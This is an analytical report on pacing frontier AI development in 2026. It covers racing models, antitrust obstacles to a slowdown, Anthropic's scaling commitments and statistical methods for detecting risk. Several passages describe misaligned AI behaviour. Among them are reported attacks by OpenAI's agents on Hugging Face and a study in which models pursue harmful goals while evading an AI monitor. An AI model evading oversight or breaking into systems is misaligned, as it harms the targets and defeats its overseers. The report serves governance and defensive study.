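If everyone's capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it must lower its safety, *s*, enough to discourage the runner-up. If the runner-up is behind by Δ in capability, it can win only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. Its expected payoff from losing is *s*(1 − *e*). It stops competing when the two payoffs are equal, so the strongest team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. The strongest team is therefore fully careful only if its lead Δ is at least *e*.

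In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. The formulas give these chances of disaster for a fierce race (*e* = 1, μ = 2) and a milder one (*e* = 0.5, μ = 6):

| What each team knows | Fierce race, 2 teams | Fierce race, 5 teams | Milder race, 2 teams | Milder race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
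| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception here is the milder race in which teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that race, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know their own or everyone's. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if both enmity and μ are low.

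Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now compare each other's models on public indexes, so they are closer to the case in which everyone's capability is known. Secrecy would not necessarily make them safer, because real developers, unlike the teams in the model, can make agreements and need information to check that others are complying. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements require. The best disclosures would therefore show whether a rival is keeping its promises while revealing as little as possible about how close it is to winning.

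The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. In practice, customers want AI models that follow instructions, so some safety work pays for itself and companies have less reason to skimp on it. This incentive helps with failures that customers notice, but much less with those that occur rarely or appear only once a model is far more capable.

The assumption of a single race is also doubtful. Real developers release many models, see each other's accidents and can respond to each other's restraint. After the July break-ins, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI development might have to slow so that society could prepare. According to Berkowitz, by mid-September the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other.

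That is good evidence that rivals will talk about coordinating, which the model rules out, but weaker evidence that they will coordinate, because a company gives up little by endorsing a slower pace. A better test is whether a company keeps to a slower pace after a rival has nearly caught up.

### Many rivals or one

When many developers are close rivals, capability restraint is likely to be the binding constraint, because none of them can pause alone for long and a joint slowdown is harder to sustain. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of keeping to a slowdown, the chance that all of them do is 66% with four developers and 35% with ten.

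A single developer with a long lead can slow down whenever it chooses, but fewer outsiders can check what it is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Hugging Face's investigators could switch to another company's model when OpenAI's model blocked them. If one developer dominated, people would have fewer such alternatives, and evaluators would have no comparable model to help them judge its claims. Risk evaluation could then become the binding constraint instead.

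Dominance also concentrates power. A company whose AI nobody can match could use it against competitors, customers or even a government that depends on it. The racing model covers only accidents, so it treats a front-runner with a large enough lead as completely safe, whatever the company does after winning.

Competition officials tend to emphasize this side of the problem, as in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The racing model is compatible with that view, since competition can make all developers hurry before one of them wins and still limit what the winner does with its power.

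### Competition law as a limit on coordination

A company may legally slow down on its own, but section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements among companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel limiting output. A slowdown that needs fewer companies is easier to arrange, but it also covers a larger share of the market.

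On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, under the Sherman Act. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

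The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as digging a moat around their businesses, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to add an exemption to defense legislation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

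The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among today's leaders could also protect them from newcomers and from each other. But guidance from the antitrust agencies would be a milder remedy than a formal exemption. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance, such as prompt answers to companies that ask whether a planned collaboration is legal. Felstead (2026) had also argued in March, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, that policymakers already had the tools they needed.

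Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research or agreeing on test standards, but it is less certain to protect an agreement to slow down. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision that arguably prevents courts from weighing harm to competition against other benefits. The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and they lost.

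It is harder to establish whether the law is what prevents a slowdown. The companies' lobbying for an exemption is weak evidence that it is. Under the price and bypass tests, effort spent on removing an obstacle suggests that the obstacle binds, but an exemption would also be worth having for commercial reasons. Altman's decision to go ahead without one suggests that the law was not stopping all cooperation. The movement test would be more informative. If the agencies approved a specific slowdown and the companies still did not carry it out, the obstacle would be the companies' incentives or their inability to verify each other's conduct.

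### Anthropic's lead as a trigger

A company can also promise, without an agreement, to adjust its conduct to what its rivals do. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Such promises do not remove the legal risk entirely, because the consumers' lawsuit treats one executive's public essay as an offer and another executive's response as acceptance.

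Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most detailed set of these promises. It covers three scenarios:

| Scenario | Conditions | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
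| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay |

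A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, which GovAI calls a very high bar. As of November 2026 it was unclear whether any Anthropic model had crossed it, because the company had said in its share-sale filing that the threshold was met but had not said so for Claude Mythos 5.2. The promise also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, so the company's expectations about future models, as stated in the filing, could be enough for the promise to apply.

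The condition about competitors is even harder for an outsider to check. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant lead" in months or name an index for measuring either. If a public index showed that every rival's released models were far behind, the first scenario would be more likely, but a rival could still have an equally capable model that it had not released. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

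Anthropic's risk reports, published every three to six months, could give outsiders some evidence of how it sees its lead. If Anthropic judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high and partly justifies going ahead by citing the risk from other developers, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Outsiders could then check the comparison against public indexes, although Anthropic could redact parts of it. A pause would be weak evidence that one of the scenarios applies, because Anthropic says it may pause even when none does.

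Anthropic's promise to delay also depends on a lead that shrinks during the delay. If the company is 8 points ahead on an index and its closest rival gains 2 points a month, a complete halt uses up the lead in four months. If Anthropic considers a lead of less than two months insignificant, the promise expires after two months, whether or not the company has finished its argument for safety.

The most serious gap is between the first two scenarios. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and one rival with poor safeguards is about to build another. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures, so neither promise to delay applies. The general promise to adopt better safeguards might still apply, but it does not require a delay. In the racing model, the winner is careless when the top two teams are close, yet Appendix A leaves Anthropic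 free to continue in that case. Anthropic accepts this because it believes that if it alone paused, the least careful developers would set the pace.

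## Combining signals and avoiding false alarms

No single figure shows whether Anthropic has a significant lead, and the same is true of the binding constraint. Each kind of signal bears on some constraints more than others, arrives with its own delay and has its own typical error:

| Signal | Constraints it bears on most | Delay | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Risk evaluation, plus safety progress or developer security when a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready | Days or weeks of testing, after months of research | Weak elicitation, saturated tests and models that recognize a test |
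| Spread of frontier-level weights | Societal resilience, plus developer security if thieves took the weights | Roughly four to eight months for open releases, but a theft may never come to light | Scores on benchmarks that developers have tuned their models to, and averages that hide a dangerous skill |
| Security incidents | Developer security and safety progress | From about a week to seven months in the 2026 cases | Changes in how many incidents people find and disclose |
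| Distribution of compute | Capability restraint | Early, because companies install chips before training on them | Chips that companies smuggle or rent abroad |
| Market concentration and leads | Capability restraint, plus risk evaluation if one developer dominates | Weeks for model scores, months for revenue | Unreleased models and inconsistent accounting |

These signals cover societal resilience least, because most of them describe AI companies. An analyst should add direct measures of defenses outside those companies, such as how long software maintainers take to fix the flaws that AI finds.

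Before new results arrive, the analyst writes down how likely each constraint is to be the binding one. For each signal, they estimate how often it would appear if a given constraint were binding and how often it would appear if that constraint were not. They group signals that share a source, so that each source counts only once, and update the probabilities. Then they compare the new probabilities with the threshold they had already set for redirecting effort.

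### The arithmetic of evidence

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the binding constraint has moved since the last review. A certain signal appears 80% of the time when it has moved and 10% of the time when it has not. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if the constraint moved ÷ chance if it did not).

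The old odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the signal multiplies them by 8, so the new odds are 2, or a probability of 67%. A second independent signal of equal strength raises the odds to 16. But a second report adds little if it mostly repeats the first:

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the constraint moved |
|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| One signal | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent signals | 16 | 94% |
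| Two signals, the second copying the first half the time | 3.3 | 77% |
| Two signals, the second copying the first 90% of the time | 2.2 | 68% |
| One signal, while a second independent one fails to appear | 0.44 | 31% |

Reports on AI safety often repeat the same evidence. In 2026, Anthropic's August risk report, METR's study and Anthropic's share-sale filing all addressed the company's pace of progress. All three relied on Anthropic's internal records, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

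The last row of the table is a reminder to record signals that fail to appear. An analyst who records only the signals that do appear will nearly always conclude that something has changed. If five independent signals each have a 10% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one appears when nothing has changed is 41%. Requiring at least two of the five cuts that chance to 8%. If each signal appears 80% of the time after a real change, the stricter rule still detects 99% of real changes, but only if all five signals respond to the same change.

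The 80% and 10% figures are usually guesses, since nobody has a long record of binding constraints in AI safety. If the signal's false alarm rate is 30% instead of 10%, one signal raises the probability only to 40%, and two raise it to 64%. An analyst should try a range of values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

A signal that fits two constraints equally well can't distinguish between them. Suppose each of five constraints starts with a 20% chance of being the binding one, and a serious break-in by an AI model is 80% likely if either developer security or safety progress binds, and 10% likely otherwise. After a break-in, the probability rises to 42% for each of those two constraints and falls to 5% for each of the others. To distinguish between the top two, the analyst needs evidence that is more likely under one than the other. For example, the movement test checks whether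 incidents stop after a company improves its containment without changing its models.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for larger versions of this calculation. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. New evidence about one node changes the probabilities elsewhere in the network. If two reports rely on the same company's records, the analyst can draw arrows to both from a single node for those records, which avoids counting the records twice. Where data are scarce, experts supply estimates, weighted by their confidence.

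Jackson and colleagues also object that companies treat most hacking thresholds as yes-or-no points, which leaves no room for likelihoods. A network would let an analyst see a threshold approaching. They illustrate the method with AI-assisted phishing, but acknowledge that its use in AI risk management has been little explored. A network full of guessed probabilities can look more precise than it is, so it is probably best to start with a small one that covers a single decision.

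How high the probability must be before someone acts depends on what each mistake costs. If acting on a false alarm costs *F* and missing a real change costs *M*, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

At a probability of 67%, acting makes sense unless a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss. Even at 20%, the probability before any signal arrives, acting makes sense if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as a week of extra checks, therefore need much less evidence than a long pause in training.

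### Detecting a change in a noisy series

Some indicators are measured regularly, such as the weekly share of training environments that reviewers find flawed. Reacting to every bad week would produce frequent false alarms, but waiting for one extreme week could miss a steady deterioration. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until their total is convincing evidence of a change.

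The analyst first converts each reading into *y*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its usual average. The running total is

*C*<sub>new</sub> = the larger of 0 and (*C*<sub>old</sub> + *y* − *k*),

and the alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a chosen level *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the size of the shift that the analyst wants to catch. It pulls the total back toward zero while nothing has changed. A second total can watch for falls in the same way.

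*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives an example with 15 readings. The usual average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, but from the eighth reading the true average is about 56.5. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the total develops as follows:

| Reading | Value | *y* | Running total *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
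| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm sounds at the twelfth reading, the fifth after the change. A conventional control chart, which requires a single reading more than three standard deviations from the average, gives no alarm at any of the 15 readings.

Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The textbook's figures for *h* = 5, and a standard approximation for lower levels, show the trade-off for a chart that watches for both rises and falls:

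| Alarm level *h* | Average readings before a false alarm | Average readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 59 | About 6 |
| 4 | About 170 | About 8 |
| 5 | 465 | 10 |

The trade-off is favorable because each step adds about two readings of delay and roughly triples the time between false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a general bound that underlies this pattern. For a total that tracks changes in one direction, the average time to a false alarm is at least *e*<sup>*h*</sup> readings, so adding 1 to *h* multiplies the guaranteed minimum by about 2.7.

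The frequency of readings matters even more. With weekly readings, a chart set at 5 gives a false alarm about once in nine years and detects the shift in ten weeks. With quarterly readings, detecting the same shift takes more than two and a half years. Outsiders who rely on Anthropic's risk reports, which come out no more than quarterly, could notice a sudden jump but would probably notice gradual deterioration far too late.

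The textbook also describes a "headstart", which is useful when work resumes after a pause. If the total restarts at *h*/2 instead of zero, the average delay falls from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430. A company that has just lifted a freeze on its training environments, and isn't sure the repairs worked, could start its chart at *h*/2.

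These charts assume a stable average, which many AI indicators lack. Benchmark scores rise every few months, so charting them directly would set off an alarm even if progress was exactly on trend. The analyst should instead chart the gap between each score and a forecast made beforehand. Cumulative sums are slightly slower than ordinary control charts to catch very large jumps, so running both is sensible.

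### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Detecting that a danger has grown doesn't show whether safeguards have grown with it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring both. It uses key risk indicators as measurable stand-ins for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and key control indicators for how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get past a model's filters. When a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a matching threshold, or development stops until it does.

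The two thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, the most harm that society is willing to accept, so fixing any two of the three determines the other. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance a year of a major attack. If a model would create a 5% chance without safeguards, they have to prevent 80% of the risk. If its successor would create a 10% chance, they have to prevent 90%. In general,

required reduction = 1 − tolerance ÷ risk without safeguards.

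Safeguards that prevent 85% of the risk are good enough for the first model but too weak for the second. A constraint can therefore start to bind even when the safeguards haven't changed.

The framework helps with diagnosis because it sorts controls by what they protect. A shortfall in containment points to developer security, and a shortfall in the filters and limits on a deployed model points to safety progress. For models clearly capable of serious harm, the framework requires positive evidence that they won't cause it, and a lack of that evidence could point to either safety progress or risk evaluation. If a company sees a shortfall and continues anyway, the problem is capability restraint. The framework also recommends external risk indicators that bear on societal resilience, such as criminals' growing use of AI.

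The framework's numerical thresholds are hard to justify. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues admit that such links are still difficult to establish with current methods. Control indicators have a similar problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unresolved how to judge safeguards that have no long record of use.

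Companies have adopted little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies on 65 criteria based on the framework. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, without which nobody can calculate how strong the safeguards need to be. A policy combining the industry's best practices would have scored 54%, so a large part of the gap is not due to missing science. SaferAI, which led work on the framework, also did the scoring, and it assessed written promises instead of conduct. The scores therefore show how little of the method companies have committed to, but not whether the method reduces harm.

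### A warning system modeled on bank regulation

A company's own indicators can look acceptable while risk builds up across the industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares this with banking before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators examined banks one by one and overlooked the risks they shared. Its proposal borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the crisis, and covers the models that AI companies use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated.

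In one part of the system, companies, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities, thefts and misaligned behavior to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass these reports to expert groups with response plans already agreed. It would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same technique defeating the safeguards of two companies within one reporting period.

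The other part sets safeguards according to three measures. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

Compute-at-Risk = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours is the total time experts spend attacking the model, with more weight given to independent testers and those with fuller access. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

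In Mehta's worked example, a company uses an invented model as a research assistant:

| Measure | Result | Illustrative threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-Risk, best estimate | 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Below the top tier |
| Compute-at-Risk, cautious estimate | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | In the top tier |
| Red-team hours, weighted | 588 | 1,000 | Too little testing |
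| Robustness score | 0.62 | 0.75 | Too fragile |

The tier is based on the cautious estimate, which is higher because the company disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the coordinator assumes the upper end of the range for autonomy and reach. The company then has to isolate the model from most of the network, stop it from writing to production software, stop adding users and accept an independent evaluation.

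Weighting the hours gives companies a reason to let outsiders in. Testers worked 1,680 hours on the model, but the company's own team did 1,200 of them, and each of those counts as only 0.3 hours. Reaching 1,000 weighted hours would take another 1,370 hours of internal testing, or about 410 from a fully independent institute with complete access. But the measure counts effort, not findings, so testers could reach the threshold by repeating the same attacks. Mehta suggests discounting duplicated work.

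The relative scale for autonomy is a more serious flaw. If a rival deployed a model twice as autonomous as the current leader, the example model's autonomy score would halve. Its cautious Compute-at-Risk would fall to 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the model would leave the top tier without becoming any safer. For the same reason, a rise in autonomy across the whole industry would barely change the scores. This matters because the system also tightens every company's safeguards when total Compute-at-Risk grows quickly. The system would have to detect such a rise through other inputs, such as scores on standard agent tasks. A fixed scale for autonomy would be better.

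Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. Auditors can't check capability on a balance sheet, and no central bank can rescue the world from a misaligned system after the safeguards fail. Neither US agency that would run the proposed system has the power to demand reports. The paper contains no experiments, and its thresholds are illustrative. Even without those thresholds, any evaluator can adopt the paper's most useful idea, which is to count missing information against the company that withheld it.

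### Proposals that researchers have tried on data

The best-tested way of combining signals comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They measured 13 warning signs in 13 AI models, using 29 sets of tasks. The signs fall under three factors: motives that conflict with people's intentions, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They averaged the signs within each factor and multiplied the three results, because a model is most dangerous when all three are high.

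They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful goal while an AI monitor checked its work. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the goal and the monitor missed it. Across models, the correlation between the combined score and the failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Capability alone did not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers attribute the gap to monitoring evasion.

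This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the models are not fully independent. The correlation for individual scenarios was only 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario from the same warning signs they had scored, which makes some correlation likely. A stronger test would use incidents that other people recorded.

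The study comes closer to identifying a binding constraint than the correlation alone does. After finding a model's weakest factor, the researchers targeted that factor in training or monitoring, and the model failed less often. This is a small-scale movement test that companies could repeat on their own models.

Governments' preparations are harder to test. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) used public documents to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. It found that 16 countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards and 16 had them for monitoring risks, but only six had them for reporting incidents and only five for controlling deployment. This suggests that many governments could notice a danger but not learn from incidents or act on what they noticed, which bears on both societal resilience and capability restraint.

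The World Internet Conference's assessment gives no overall scores or rankings, so a strong indicator can't hide a weak one. To reach the second-highest tier for incident reporting, for example, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and evidence that it has handled a real incident. But the Conference did not check whether better-prepared countries suffer less harm, and it warns that failing to find an arrangement doesn't mean none exists.

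### How indicators fail, and what can be done

People start to aim at a measure once something depends on it. Developers tune their models to public benchmarks, and banks chose favorable assumptions when calculating their own risk. Bank regulators responded by requiring a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. Mehta proposes the same for AI, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's figure and the standard one, and outside audits. Evaluators can also keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. These remedies make gaming harder but don't end it, because a company can still improve its score on the standard formula without reducing the danger.

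A company may also gain by not declaring that it has crossed a threshold. If a pace of 2 triggers a long delay and 1.99 triggers nothing, even an honest company has a strong incentive to choose the lower estimate whenever it is in doubt. Raising safeguards in small steps reduces what it can gain from a slightly lower estimate. Regulators can also apply the threshold to the top of the uncertainty range. METR's interval for Anthropic's pace reached 2.8, so a threshold of 2 would have counted as crossed under this rule, and the company could have changed that only by providing better evidence. The drawback is more false alarms, which is acceptable if the early safeguards impose little burden.

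Much of the evidence comes from the companies being judged. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that many of the most informative signs of automated AI research, such as how many experiments AI agents run and how often they fail, are private company data. It recommends that companies build their own monitoring from these figures. This would improve the measurements but leave the companies in control of them.

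An analyst can allow for this bias. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is over a threshold, and that the company would say the model is under the threshold 95% of the time if it is under and 60% of the time if it is over. A reassuring statement then lowers the probability that the model is over only to 14%, while an admission raises it to 67%, so statements against a company's own interest deserve much more weight than reassurances. Giving outsiders direct access is a better remedy, and METR's study at Anthropic shows that this is practical, despite the redactions.

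The method is least reliable when several constraints bind at once. Under the weakest-link rule, if developer security and safety progress both score 0.3, raising either one alone to 0.4 changes nothing. A movement test on either one would therefore show no effect, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that some other constraint binds. To avoid this error, analysts can test improvements in pairs whenever two constraints have similar probabilities. For instance, some teams could both tighten containment and retrain the model, while others make only one of the changes. Five constraints make ten possible pairs, so analysts have to use the earlier evidence to narrow the list first. No comparable experiment is possible for constraints that depend on governments or on the whole industry.

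## Competing diagnoses of late 2026

The main dispute over AI safety in late 2026 is about constraints of this kind, which depend on governments and the whole industry. That summer, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, read the letter as making three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. Some people reject one of these claims, and those who accept all three disagree about what is missing.

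### Time for safety work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that safety work needs time to catch up with capabilities. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, then, lack of time barely constrained safety work in 2023 but constrains it heavily now.

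Two developments persuaded Amodei. AI had begun to drastically speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

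His plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added principles for legislation, including a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

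The AI Futures Project agrees that time is scarce but wants much more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI accelerates safety research. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. In the group's model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the medians of wide ranges, but they are far shorter than the slowdown Lifland calls for.

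Lifland would therefore have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Some of the best support for this view comes from inside Anthropic. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who said in September that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and that researchers were not clearly on track to find one. This admission deserves extra weight because it concerns his own employer's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without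 argument that competent work and moderate caution will be enough for later ones.

### Missing measurements and missing mechanisms

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, argues that risk evaluation is weak because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would probably approve some dangerous models.

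Westover does not want to wait for better science, because he thinks the Hugging Face attack and known security failures are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. He proposes stopgaps that don't require anyone to prove a model safe, such as banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research, or cutting the compute used for that research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. If such rules work, governments could reduce the danger without first improving risk evaluation, which could then be the weakest of the five constraints without being the binding one.

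In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says the problem is that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. He distinguishes three designs: input limits, which restrict resources such as compute; safety gates, which require developers to meet a standard before continuing; and speed limits, which cap progress over a given period. He would combine all three in sequence, but thinks practical problems make most of them almost unworkable today. Input limits, for example, look fairly easy to game.

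Leicht expects politicians to act once the speed of AI progress alarms them, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a good mechanism by then, politicians will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or banning new models. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks political will is the first bottleneck for restraint. If Leicht is right, drafting rules is now more useful than winning support for them.

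### Defenders, control and the case against slowing down

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues for putting societal resilience first, at least in cybersecurity. He thinks security depends on who adopts new capabilities, how, and how fast. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into any organization they wanted, so defenders may have more to gain from AI. Attackers have also had AI for deceiving people for several years, and it has not completely changed how they operate. On this view, restricting the best closed models mainly hurts defenders, because attackers can use open-weight models that nobody monitors.

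The evidence from October 2026 is mixed. So many critical software flaws came to light that people called it "Black October". Lambert cites reports that emergency responders were strained, which suggests that defensive capacity was scarce, but he also takes the strain as a sign that the system was working. Saxe's argument is harder to extend to biology. Fist and Khan point out that developers can find and patch software flaws before attackers get the same AI, while protective equipment and other defenses against an engineered virus might not be ready in time.

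Another objection is that resilience addresses the wrong danger. danielms (2026) argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that recursive self-improvement at the frontier is the urgent threat, that current open-weight models cannot do it, and that smaller labs lack the compute to try. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models, so this defense is partly self-interested. But the argument about compute is sound if self-improvement needs many large experiments.

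In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that extra money would probably do more good in control (security for AI agents) than in alignment research, because known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They say companies need research on controlling more capable agents, better tools based on existing methods, and organizational changes that get staff to use them. The constraint they identify is largely weak developer security. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capabilities given enough investment, and they would manage the pace of frontier development mainly through standards for how companies are run. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

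In a September note, Narayanan argued that automating research tasks does not by itself lead to an intelligence explosion. AI can take over any task that people can specify, but people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. That bottleneck helps them stay in control, so he thinks regulators should focus on a closed loop in which AI improves itself without human involvement.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts a number on a similar doubt. On his reading of the data, the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple loop, each gain leads to another gain *r* times as large, so the total is

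1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

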